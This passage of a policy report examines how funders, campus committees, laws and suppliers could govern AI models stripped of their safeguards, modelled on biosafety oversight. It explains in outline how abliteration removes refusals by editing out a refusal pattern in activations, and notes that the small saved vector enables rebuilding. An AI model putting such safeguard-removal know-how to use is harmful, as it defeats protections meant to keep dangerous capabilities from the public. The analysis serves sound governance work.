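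Researchers would also need a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal them. NIH's committees on access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are difficult or impossible to challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed response times and appeals to an independent body for their scheme, and both would suit AI grants equally well.

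### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Applicants for funding from Stanford's AI institute already face a condition of this kind, the university's Ethics and Society Review. In its first year, the review panel considered 41 proposals, according to a 2021 evaluation by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein and colleagues. The problems the panel raised most often included harm to minority groups and dual use.

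In surveys and interviews, 58% of participating researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The people who ran the review also evaluated it, and researchers who hope for another grant may be reluctant to criticise a condition of getting one. Even so, researchers evidently found the review tolerable, which answers one common worry. Other Stanford funders, including the Woods Institute for the Environment, later adopted the review.

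The review comes before the grant, so a team that decided a year later to post a model online with its safeguards removed would already have passed it. To deal with safeguard removal, the institute would need to add a continuing condition, such as a duty to ask for approval again before sharing altered weights. It could enforce this by withholding the next instalment of the grant.

### Investors and payment processors

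Companies that sell stripped models don't need research grants, but they do need to collect payments, and most online customers pay by card. The companies that process card payments can refuse to serve a business even if it has broken no law.

Civitai, for example, hosts models for generating images, including many that people have adapted to make sexual images. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in it. In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content under pressure from payment companies. Its card processor still left in May. Civitai said the processor did not want to support a platform that allowed explicit AI-generated material. The same month, Civitai banned models made to depict real people, citing new laws as well as payment companies. It stayed online and offered customers other ways to pay, including cryptocurrency.

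Pressure from the processor changed what Civitai would host within weeks, far faster than HHS moved against EcoHealth. It also followed the processor's priorities. Card companies have long been wary of pornography because it brings them disputed charges and bad publicity, but a model that writes working exploits may cause them no trouble. Abliteration doesn't let its models describe child sexual abuse, but it sells them for offensive cyber work. That policy would suit a processor with those priorities, though nothing public suggests that one asked for it.

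Investors could scrutinize a company more closely, since they see its plans before they invest and often have a say in how it is run. They could make funding conditional on the company checking its customers' identities, or on its AI still refusing the most dangerous requests. But such conditions would conflict with the company's selling point, which is that its AI "doesn't say no", and an investor who objected to that product would probably not have backed it.

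Governments could press banks and payment processors to cut off sellers of dangerous models, but a seller would have no hearing and might never learn the reason. EcoHealth at least received written charges and several chances to reply. Pressure on payments would also miss most of the supply, because the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face are free to download.

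## Local biosafety committees

A university that takes NIH money for genetic engineering must also run a committee to oversee that work on its campus. The committee gets its authority from the grant terms. Unlike a distant funder, its members know the building and the people, and a safety officer can visit a laboratory to see whether staff are following the approved plan.

### From Asilomar to the campus

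In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Nobody knew what would happen if an engineered microbe escaped, and in 1974 a group of prominent scientists asked colleagues to postpone some experiments. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, biologists worked out precautions that would let most of the work resume, and NIH issued its first guidelines the following year. *NIH Wants to Retire the Rulebook Biology Has Used Since 1976* (2026), an article by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, traces today's institutional biosafety committee (IBC) to those guidelines.

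Because the original worry was about spliced genes, the guidelines still apply to work with engineered genetic material, whether or not it is dangerous. They cover a laboratory that uses engineered DNA to make a harmless fluorescent protein, but may not cover one that grows an unmodified bacterium that makes people ill. Many universities have local policies that require their IBCs to review work with unmodified pathogens too.

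NIH has gradually handed work to the local committees. For decades, a national committee reviewed trials that put engineered genes into patients. NIH (2018) proposed to end that review and leave the biosafety questions to the local committees. Few of the 43 comments it received wholly supported or opposed the plan, and NIH adopted the change in 2019.

### Members, containment and approval

The current guidelines, as quoted by the University of Kansas Medical Center, require a committee to have at least five members who together can judge the safety of genetic engineering. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the surrounding community. Some animal research also requires a member who specialises in containing animals, according to a self-assessment form on the University of Miami's website. NIH (2024) gave committees and safety officers additional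 duties related to gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than they would by ordinary inheritance.

A scientist registers a project by describing the organism, the genetic changes and the planned experiments. The committee then decides how strictly the laboratory must contain the work, using two easily confused scales that both run from 1 to 4. Risk groups classify the organism by how ill it makes people, how easily it spreads and whether a treatment exists, while biosafety levels describe the laboratory.

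The risk group and the biosafety level often match, but they don't have to. The committee starts from the risk group of the unmodified organism and asks whether the genetic changes make it more or less dangerous. It also considers what staff will do with the organism, because needles can prick people and some procedures throw droplets into the air. In an example from a draft NIH template for committee minutes (NIH, 2026), researchers inject mice with a modified virus at level 2 and keep them there for 72 hours, after which the mice can move to level 1.

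The committee can approve a project, approve it with conditions, or defer it until the scientist supplies more information. Members may not vote on projects in which they have a stake. Review takes time, and William & Mary tells its scientists, on its *Institutional Biosafety Committee* page, to submit projects that need full review four weeks before the meeting.

After approval, the committee reviews the work periodically, and a biosafety officer may inspect the laboratory on its behalf. Institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses and rule violations to NIH within 30 days. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, they must report a spill or other accident immediately if it clearly exposed someone at biosafety level 2, or may have exposed someone at level 3 or 4.

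### The institutional review entity

An IBC mainly asks whether people can do an experiment without infecting themselves or their neighbours, while the institutional review entity (IRE) asks whether the result could cause serious harm even if nothing goes wrong in the laboratory. Universities already had IREs under the 2014 dual-use policy. The July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research gives them a part in the risk-benefit analysis and the yearly checks, and requires them to keep records that prove compliance.

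An institutional review entity (IRE), like an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), needs at least five members, but all of an IRE's members must have expertise in the life sciences. The U.S. Government encourages universities to include local residents and IBC members on the IRE but doesn't require it. It also suggests non-disclosure agreements for IRE members because they may see sensitive details, whereas an IBC has to publish its minutes.

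The policy has two rules about who needs an IRE. One passage requires it only of institutions that propose or support federally funded research with DGOF potential. Another requires every institution with any federal life-science funding to set one up by 16 January 2027. A college whose only federally funded life-science research is on pond ecology would need an IRE under the second passage but not the first.

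If a research group wants to remove a model's safeguards, its university would need to know how the group will keep the stripped model from leaking, which is the kind of question an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) considers. The university would also need to know whether the group should make or publish the model at all, which is the kind of question an institutional review entity (IRE) considers.

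### How well local committees work

Outsiders who went looking uncovered the best-known failures. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning equipment used to spray the bacteria into the air. The university did not tell federal officials until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, had asked for its records. The government suspended the university's work with listed pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. The government could impose these sanctions because a federal law covers those pathogens, whereas NIH's guidelines carry no fines.

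A later case involved a laboratory-made strain of H5N1 influenza at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In December 2019 an air hose came loose from the protective hood of a trainee working with infected ferrets. Nobody fell ill, but the journalist Alison Young reported in *USA Today* in 2023 that the university took about two months to inform NIH.

Both institutions reported late, even though they had committees, trained staff and a great deal of federal money to lose. Two cases are too few to tell how often this happens, but they suggest that self-reporting is the weakest part of the system, as it was with EcoHealth Alliance.

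Committees may also lack the knowledge to judge misuse. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) raised serious doubts about whether scientists and IREs had the chance to learn how to assess the risks of publishing dangerous results. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, told the study that a scientist could reach the top of the field with "essentially no engagement with this issue". Two specialists from Sandia National Laboratories said that researchers are enthusiastic about the benefits of their own work and know little about what an adversary might do with it. An IBC's conflict rule keeps applicants from voting on their own work, but their colleagues on the committee may share their enthusiasm.

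The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) notice explains that since June 2025, institutions have had to post their IBC minutes online, and NIH has published the names of committee members. Outsiders can now tell from the minutes if a committee seldom meets or never asks a question, but not whether a laboratory kept to its conditions after the meeting.

Companies and community laboratories, where amateurs share benches and equipment, mostly fall outside the system unless they take NIH money or volunteer. When NIH began its current reform, the biosafety consultant Marian Downing listed the reform's relevance to private industry among the open questions in the Association of Public Health Laboratories' *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*.

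### The draft policy of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines altogether. NIH summarises the main changes in a comparison, on which this table draws.

| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Research with engineered DNA or RNA | Laboratory research with biohazards that could threaten human health, engineered or not |
| Low-risk projects | Delegated review not allowed | One member or a small group may approve |
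| Institution's commitment | Registers its committee and updates NIH every year | Signs an assurance, which NIH must approve, for up to four years |
| Serious incidents | Report within 30 days, some exposures immediately | Notice within 24 hours, full report within 30 days |
| Public access to incident reports | By freedom-of-information request | On the institution's website |

The wider scope corrects the old emphasis on technique. The draft also drops genetically modified plants, on which biologists had disagreed. According to NIH's (2026) summary of a meeting with members of the American Society for Microbiology, some thought IBCs should not review such plants, while others feared a gap in review.

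Delegated review should give committees more time for dangerous projects. One member could approve work with well-understood cell lines, for example, and tell the rest of the committee afterwards. NIH would still decide on new pathogens that nobody has yet classified, and on first requests to relax containment for the two highest risk groups. An approval would last at most three years, after which the scientist would have to submit a new registration.

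Every incident report would go online, including reports of animal bites and other minor accidents that NIH doesn't need to see. The draft form, also published by NIH (2026), covers the timeline, the training of the people involved, the root cause and a schedule for fixing it. It includes no names except the lead scientist's.

Publicity could make people less willing to report. The draft partly addresses this by adding a second, confidential way to report near-misses to a new national data centre, which would remove identifying details. NIH promises not to use these reports to punish anyone, provided that nobody was infected and nothing escaped into the environment. If institutions use the centre, it would also begin to build a national collection of laboratory incidents, which does not yet exist.

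The comment period closed on 19 October. Brookings' *US biosafety policy and regulations* (2026) page advertised a discussion of the subject for 5 November, but NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH issues that policy, so they could not apply before June 2027.

### A university group with a stripped model

Suppose a university group wants to abliterate GLM-5.3, test which of the model's defences survive, and keep the altered weights for a year to repeat the tests. The group has a known location, an employer and probably a grant, so a local committee could oversee it much as an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) oversees a virologist.

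On the registration form, the group would state which model it will use, what evaluators have found about the model's dangerous abilities, whether anyone has already posted a comparable version without safeguards, and what the group will do with the model. Counting how often the model refuses requests is fairly safe. Giving a model without safeguards an internet connection and tools for running code is more like spraying a pathogen into the air, because the model could then affect things outside the laboratory.

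Containment would depend on these answers. A simple scheme, proposed here and not in use anywhere, might have three levels.

| Stripped model | Storage and access | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Little dangerous ability | Password-protected university computer | One committee member |
| Serious dangerous ability, but a comparable stripped model is already public | Encrypted storage, named users, a log of every use | One specialist and the campus security officer |
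| Serious dangerous ability, and no comparable stripped model is public | As above, on a machine with no internet connection; two people must authorise any copy | Full committee |

If evaluators judged GLM-5.3's hacking ability serious, a group that removed the model's safeguards on the day of release would have belonged in the bottom row. Within days the group could have moved up to the middle row, because other people had posted altered versions. The three-year approvals in NIH's draft would therefore be far too long for this work, and a committee might review its decision every few months.

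The storage rules would have to cover the intermediate copies of the weights saved during training, any backups, and, if the group rents machines for a model this size, the weights stored on someone else's premises. They would also have to cover the model's answers if those include working exploits. A group that only needs to know how often the model complied could keep the scores and delete the answers.

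Abliteration also produces a short list of numbers that the group should secure as carefully as the modified weights. In its simplest form, the technique finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusal, then edits the weights so that they can no longer produce it. In a model whose internal states are lists of 8,192 numbers, the pattern is one such list. At two bytes a number, it takes up about 16 kilobytes, small enough to email. Anyone with that list and the public model could quickly rebuild the stripped version. Securing the list and the weights would achieve little if hobbyists have already abliterated the same model.

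The campus security officer would take on the biosafety officer's role by reading the access log, confirming that the isolated machine really is isolated, and checking that each copy is in the location recorded on the form. This inspection can miss a stolen copy, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Microbes pose a similar problem, since a thief can take a drop from a vial and grow more.

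Reportable incidents would include a missing storage device, a login by someone not on the list, an unapproved internet connection, and a test showing that the model is more dangerous than the committee had assumed. The group could follow NIH's proposed timetable by notifying its funder within 24 hours and fully explaining the cause within 30 days. Early notice is less useful than in biology in one way, because a doctor can treat an exposed worker but nobody can recall leaked weights. It would still give the university time to change passwords and hosting platforms time to look for copies.

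An AI committee could publish its minutes, as institutional biosafety committees do. NIH lets institutions leave out exact locations for security reasons, but not the names of the organisms they work with. The AI committee could likewise name the model but leave out where its weights are stored.

University ethics boards for research on people would not fill this role. One would become involved if the group recruited novices to test how much a model with its safeguards removed helped them. Under US rules, however, the board should protect the participants and should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, which are the risk that matters here.

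Finding members may be the hardest part of setting up a similar committee for AI, because the applicant could be the only person on campus who understands abliteration well. Small institutions solve this problem in biology by using an IBC run by an outside organisation, and several universities could similarly share an AI committee. Two members unaffiliated with the universities would still be useful, though a leaked model could reach people far beyond the "surrounding community" that such members represent on an IBC.

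### Committees at AI companies

Some AI companies have internal bodies that do part of what a local biosafety committee does. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it trained them to misbehave, and its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council. The nearest example at universities is Stanford's review of proposals for its AI institute.

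OpenAI's group had an advantage over any campus committee because it saw the results while the company could still decide not to release the weights. But its members are the company's own safety leaders, and it lacks the community representatives and public minutes that let outsiders judge an IBC's work. A company under pressure to release a model has at least as strong a conflict of interest as a professor's colleagues do, so it would most need to copy these two features.

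### A hobbyist with a pseudonym

If someone abliterates an 8-billion-parameter model on a gaming computer at home and uploads it to Hugging Face under an invented name, no institution has signed an assurance. No committee therefore receives a registration form, and no safety officer has a right to enter the room.

Containment fails too, but because the hobbyist wants other people to have the model. The university group wants to contain its model, and a committee can help it do so. The release that the university would report as an accident is the purpose of the hobbyist's project. Nobody has a duty to report that release, and a report would add nothing to the public page where the hobbyist announces the model.

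Even if the hobbyist turned out to be a doctoral student in computer science, a rule like NIH's would cover only research that the university conducts or sponsors, and a weekend project on the student's own computer is probably neither. A university could write a stricter rule into its employment contracts, but it could enforce that rule only if someone connected the student to the account.

A hobbyist who removes safeguards from models could volunteer for review, as some amateur biologists do when they join a community laboratory with safety rules. Joining gives those biologists access to equipment they lack at home, but someone abliterating a small model already has everything the job requires except a place to post the result.

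## Laws that bind everyone

Funding conditions and campus committees don't cover private companies or people working at home. The United States has a law that does cover them for a short list of especially dangerous pathogens, regardless of who funds the work. Canada requires licenses for work with a much wider range of pathogens.

### Registration in the United States, licences in Canada

Congress created the legal basis for the Federal Select Agent Program in 2002, the year after anthrax letters killed five Americans. HHS lists the agents and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and the Department of Agriculture lists those that threaten animals and plants. The lists name about sixty agents and toxins, and the departments must review the lists at least every two years.

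Any institution that wants to keep a listed agent must register, and so must each person with access to it. The FBI first checks those people's backgrounds, and the law excludes some people, such as those with serious criminal convictions. The Congressional Research Service reports that 226 institutions and 8,599 people were registered in 2023. Each institution names a responsible official and writes plans for safety, security and emergencies, which the government must certify. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and a laboratory needs permission to send a listed agent to another laboratory. HHS's inspector general can impose civil penalties for violations, and anyone who knowingly keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

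Some worrying agents are not listed, including horsepox.

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, regulates pathogens by risk group instead of by a short list. Anyone who wants to produce, store, import or otherwise work with a human pathogen in risk groups 2 to 4 needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada. These groups include common germs such as salmonella. The requirements are stricter for more dangerous pathogens, and people who handle the most sensitive agents need a security clearance. Every licence names a biological safety officer, and breaches can lead to fines or prison.

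The Act applied to the University of Alberta when Noyce and Evans built their horsepox virus there, but it did not stop them. A licence of this kind mainly settles whether people can do the work safely and securely, and not usually whether they should do it at all.

### Vials and files

These laws are enforceable partly because pathogens are hard to get. Someone who wants a listed bacterium usually has to get it from a laboratory that already has it, and that laboratory commits a crime by giving it to an unregistered person. Working with it safely takes equipment and rooms that an inspector can check, and the paperwork names a person who is accountable for mistakes.

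Laboratories can also count their samples, so they can tell when some are missing. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported thirty vials missing, and the FBI soon began investigating. A jury later convicted him, mostly of financial offences but also of improperly shipping plague samples to Tanzania. Nobody ever established what happened to the vials.

An open-weight model has none of these features. Nobody needs a supplier's cooperation to get a file that millions have downloaded, and a register of everyone who holds a copy would be out of date within hours. Registering only the people who modify models would be difficult because they would lose nothing by leaving the system, whereas registered scientists who leave lose access to the pathogen. The number of modifiers is not the obstacle, since Sokhansanj's count of uncensored models involved far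 fewer accounts than there are people registered to handle select agents.

A law modelled on pathogen control would have to concentrate on two things connected with safeguard removal that are still scarce: a stripped version of a powerful model that its maker has not shared, and the data-centre hardware needed to run the largest models.

### Licence terms and use policies

A developer can try to bind everyone who downloads a model by attaching terms to it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy, which lists the purposes the developer forbids. By contrast, 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets people use and change the model for almost any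 purpose.

Some policies address safeguard removal. Under Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, users must not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". People have posted abliterated Llama models anyway, and Meta does not appear to have sued any of them.

Chae and colleagues give several reasons why such policies are hard to enforce. A user may never have agreed to the policy, and American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Many model pages don't mention a policy. A permissive licence can also grant the freedom that the policy tries to restrict. Even where the terms are binding, the developer has few ways to see what people do with a downloaded model.

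Alibaba's Qwen models have several of these problems. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but their model pages and licences don't refer to it, so people who modify the models may never see it. Most of the models carry the Apache licence, which permits modification. Qwen models are also the ones people strip most often. They accounted for 19.2% of the 500 models and were the base for nearly a third of the newer repositories in Sokhansanj's count of uncensored models.

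Copyright is also a doubtful basis for these licences, because it protects human authorship and a training program, not a person, sets a model's weights. If courts decide that weights have no copyright, a developer could not use copyright law to have copies with the safeguards removed taken down. The developer would have to rely on contract, which does not bind someone who got the file from a third party.

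Developers also have little reason to sue. A hobbyist has no money to pay damages, and a lawsuit would antagonise the users the developer hoped to attract by releasing the model. A start-up that sells models with their safeguards removed would be a better target, but only if the developer chose a licence that forbids what the start-up does.

### Assisting a crime

Criminal law already covers people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. United States law makes it an offence, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, to distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits giving such information to a person known to be planning such a crime. Someone who removed a model's safeguards for a friend who was planning a bombing would face serious criminal liability under this law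 or the general law on aiding crime.

Most modifiers have no such intent and don't know who downloads their models. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by running services open to everyone, including terrorists. A modifier who posts a model for anyone to download could make a similar argument.

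Britain's Computer Misuse Act goes further for hacking. It bans supplying an "article", such as a program or data, in the belief that it is likely to be used in a computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want the crime to happen. A stripped model that writes working exploits might qualify, and a modifier who had read reports of criminals using such models would find it harder to deny believing this. But under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether an article has widespread legitimate uses, because security testers and criminals often need the same tools. No prosecutor appears to have tried to apply the offence to someone who posted a stripped language model.

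### Britain's offences for image generators

The closest thing to a law against harmful modification concerns child sexual abuse images. Offenders in Britain were adapting ordinary AI models to produce them, sometimes by training the models on pictures of a particular child. Earlier law banned the images but not the adapted models. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material online, discovered a page of links to models depicting 128 named victims.

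Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating these images. A "thing" can be a program, data or an online service, so the offence covers both a downloadable file and a website that runs the model. The maximum sentence is five years. People have a defence if they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what they possessed or supplied. A hosting company is not liable if it did not know what a user had stored and removes it promptly after finding out.

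In July 2026 the offence was still not in force. Parliament let ministers decide when most of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would take effect, and they had not yet set a date for section 72.

A related offence, under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has applied since 29 June 2026. It covers people who make, adapt or supply tools for creating fake intimate images, often called nudification tools, and carries up to three years in prison. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider the tool meant for that use, but they don't have to show what the maker privately intended. Makers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without the depicted person's consent. The offence also covers British nationals and companies acting abroad. The Home Office gave police guidance in October in *Making or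 supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

Neither offence covers the removal of safeguards from a general language model. Both depend on a particular use, which a court can infer from the training images or the advertising. Abliteration suppresses refusals of all kinds at once, so a court could seldom tell from the stripped model alone what its maker wanted it for. The British approach would suit a case where someone trained a model on methods for making pathogens, but it fits an all-purpose uncensored model poorly.

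The provision for testing would transfer more easily. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, explains that companies could not safely check whether their models would produce abuse images, because any test that produced one would create illegal material. The Act therefore lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise testers and set their conditions without returning to Parliament. They may charge testers fees, withdraw an authorisation, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The power to make these regulations took effect on 29 June.

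### No law on stripped language models

No law in force in the United States, the European Union, Britain or China appears to prohibit people from removing a general language model's safeguards or distributing the modified model. Wright notes that no federal policy requires American developers to build specific safeguards into their models, and that the voluntary federal safety checks introduced in August exempt open models.

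Bills in the US Congress mostly cover large developers. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would place binding requirements on AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That would exclude every hobbyist and surely a start-up founded in 2025. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with a duty of care for AI firms. The power to block unsafe models might in principle extend to a company that sells a model with its safeguards removed, but it would do little about copies already in circulation.

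Removing a model's safeguards takes far too little computing power to make someone a provider under the EU's AI Act. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to keep out illegal content, so a public chatbot built on a model without safeguards would break them. The rules exempt research and development that does not offer services to the public in China.

According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open models in general in July 2026, and Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, while Anthropic did not sign but said it did not support a ban. A ban would leave fewer new models for outside groups to remove safeguards from, but it would also deny those models to everyone who would use them unmodified.

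### Whether weights are speech

Any American law on sharing models would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A group that removes a model's safeguards could argue that the model's weights deserve the same protection, and that a model that will discuss forbidden subjects is a kind of reference work.

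The argument is weaker for weights than for source code, because programmers can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can understand the ideas in billions of numbers by reading them. Weights are useful mostly because a computer can run them. No appeals court appears to have decided the question.

Even if weights are speech, the government may regulate what they do. American copyright law bans breaking the digital locks on films and distributing tools for breaking them. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but found that the law targeted its function. The program remained easy to find online, so the case gives more reason to think such a ban is legal than to think it works.

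Lawmakers would therefore do better to ban models that can produce working exploits than to ban "uncensored" models. A ban on uncensored models would single out models for the subjects they discuss, and American courts usually strike down laws that restrict speech because of its content. Such a ban would also cover the model retrained to talk about Tiananmen Square.

### Four possible laws

A legislature could ban removing safeguards, ban distributing the modified models, require a licence to work on the most capable models, or make people who modify models pay for resulting harm. These options differ mainly in which people they would fail to cover.

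| Design | Anonymous and foreign modifiers | Legitimate security research | Speech objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on removal | Misses nearly all of them | Stops it unless the law exempts it | Serious, since it covers private study |
| Ban on distribution | Misses many uploaders, but hosts can delete copies | Allows private work, limits sharing | Serious, but courts have upheld a similar ban |
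| Licence for the most capable models | Misses those with their own or foreign hardware | Allows it after approval | Most serious if people need a licence to publish |
| Liability for harm | Misses anyone without a known name and assets | Allows it, but may frighten small groups | Least serious if it requires recklessness |

A ban on removing safeguards would be the hardest to enforce, because someone can abliterate a small model at home in minutes without anyone knowing. It would mainly affect people who publish their methods under their own names, such as academics. It could also criminalize a clinic whose model loses its refusals by accident, unless prosecutors had to prove intent. Police might use the offence against a suspect they had caught for another reason, but that is a small benefit to gain from making a common research technique a crime.

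Distribution is a better target because modifiers do it in public. Investigators can download a posted model, test it, and compare it with the original. Even if they never identify the uploader, the law can require a hosting company to remove the file once the company knows what it is, as the British offences in effect do. Few customers have the hardware to run the largest models themselves, so for those models a ban should also cover selling access, and a company in Palo Alto could not easily ignore such a law.

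Britain can prosecute its own nationals for what they do abroad, but it cannot prosecute foreigners who upload modified models from countries that permit it. People would also move copies to hosts in those countries, so a ban would mainly deter casual users.

Researchers could accept a narrow ban on distribution if it let them share altered weights privately with other named researchers. Limiting the ban to models with seriously dangerous abilities would also help it survive a free-speech challenge.

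The licence comes closest to Canada's approach. It would let a laboratory remove a dangerous model's safeguards under agreed security conditions, and the British testing provision shows how a government could attach such conditions. It would also protect researchers from prosecution if the law banned distribution. Requiring everyone to hold a licence, though, would work only while hardware is scarce, which may not last. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. A model that needs a data centre today may eventually run in an office, where nobody would check for a licence.

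Licensing a laboratory to hold a secret file also differs legally from requiring people to get permission before they publish. American courts are especially hostile to the second, which they call prior restraint. A licence therefore works best as an exemption from another rule.

Liability would leave people free to modify models but make them pay if someone was harmed. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and can hold a company responsible for one it has substantially modified. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so most hobbyists would be exempt. A company selling stripped models might have to pay, but a victim would still need to show that the model was defective and had caused the injury. The company's customers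 would struggle to prove a defect by claiming they had expected the model to refuse.

Proving that a modified model contributed to an attack would be difficult if the attacker ran it privately and left no record. The modifier could also blame the attacker's own decision to commit a crime. This defence does not always succeed. In the 1990s the American publisher of a manual for contract killers lost its claim to First Amendment protection after a reader used the book to murder three people, but the publisher had conceded that it meant to help criminals. Liability also comes too late for the worst cases, and no start-up could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The threat of liability is more useful for persuading companies and their insurers to check customers and keep some refusals in place.

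Gomes objects to restriction more generally, arguing that if governments limit access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody can monitor them. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar worry about gain-of-function research moving to countries with fewer rules. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff used prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions on useful technology. They are weaker evidence about a ban limited to dangerous models with their safeguards removed, because most users could keep the original model and would have no reason to go elsewhere.

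### Who should have unrestricted models

Weidmann would object even to a narrow law, because he fears the powerful would keep unrestricted models for themselves and stay in power permanently. According to Michigan Public, he is already working to keep his abliteration program available in case hosting platforms take down the models people make with it.

His picture is partly true. A company can use its own models without the refusals it imposes on customers, and Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. A licensing law would make this division official. Governments can also abuse control over what models output, as China does with its rules on political content.

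The public safety reply is that a person with a stripped model can harm people who never agreed to the risk. After the demonstration in April, Representative Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said he was frightened by how easily people could get such models, which he said could help build weapons of mass destruction. Releasing them to everyone also does not make power equal, because a government or large company can run thousands of copies in its own data centres, while an ordinary user may struggle to run one.

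Much of the disagreement depends on which refusals a law protects. Citizens need models that will discuss politics, criticise companies and explain how governments work, and a law that protected refusals to do these things would deserve Weidmann's criticism. Instructions for making a nerve agent give citizens no comparable independence. Weidmann could answer that a list of forbidden subjects tends to grow. That is a good reason to put the list in the statute, so that legislators have to vote on every addition.

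His argument is strongest for hacking. A small company or a dissident group may need an unrestricted model to find security flaws in its own systems before a hostile government does, and it may not have the connections to join a developer's access programme. A licence that only large institutions could obtain would leave such groups worse defended than their attackers. If a law restricts the most capable hacking models, small applicants need a cheap, quick way to qualify and a right to appeal a refusal.

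## Control through suppliers and hosts

A hobbyist who never applies for a grant or a licence still gets models, and sometimes computing power, from somebody else. Biologists outside the grant system similarly depend on companies that make DNA to order. There are far fewer of these companies than customers, so a government that regulates them can reach people whose work no board would review.

### How DNA suppliers screen orders

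DNA stores information as a sequence of four chemical units called bases. A researcher can send a sequence to a supplier and receive the physical DNA by post, as the horsepox team did. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call this step a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a molecule, whether a person or an AI model produced the design. A supplier that screens carefully works in four stages:

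1. It checks the customer's identity and looks for a plausible reason to want the DNA, such as a post at a research institution.
2. Software compares the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also compares the proteins that the DNA would encode, since different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.
3. If the software finds a match, a specialist examines it. Many matches are harmless, because dangerous organisms share genes with ordinary relatives. The specialist may ask the customer what the DNA is for and whether a biosafety committee has approved the work.
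4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the supplier refuses the order and may report the customer to the authorities.

For years, US suppliers screened orders for synthetic DNA voluntarily. A federal requirement from 2024 had barely begun when President Trump ordered its revision in May 2025. The government issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). These suppliers must verify their customers and screen sequences of 50 bases or more. The rules phase in over 340 days, so they should apply fully by mid-October 2027.

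The requirement still depends on federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend it to all customers, and that a suitable law has already been drafted. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), hopes that suppliers that must screen some customers will decide to screen everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects a similar effect abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American standards.

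Other gaps will be harder to close. Gigi Gronvall points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories but doesn't require them to. People can also alter a pathogen's DNA without ordering any. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to put the policy into practice quickly, and Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that the agency's funding for the job is uncertain.

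### How often screening fails

In a 2023 test conducted with the FBI's knowledge, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

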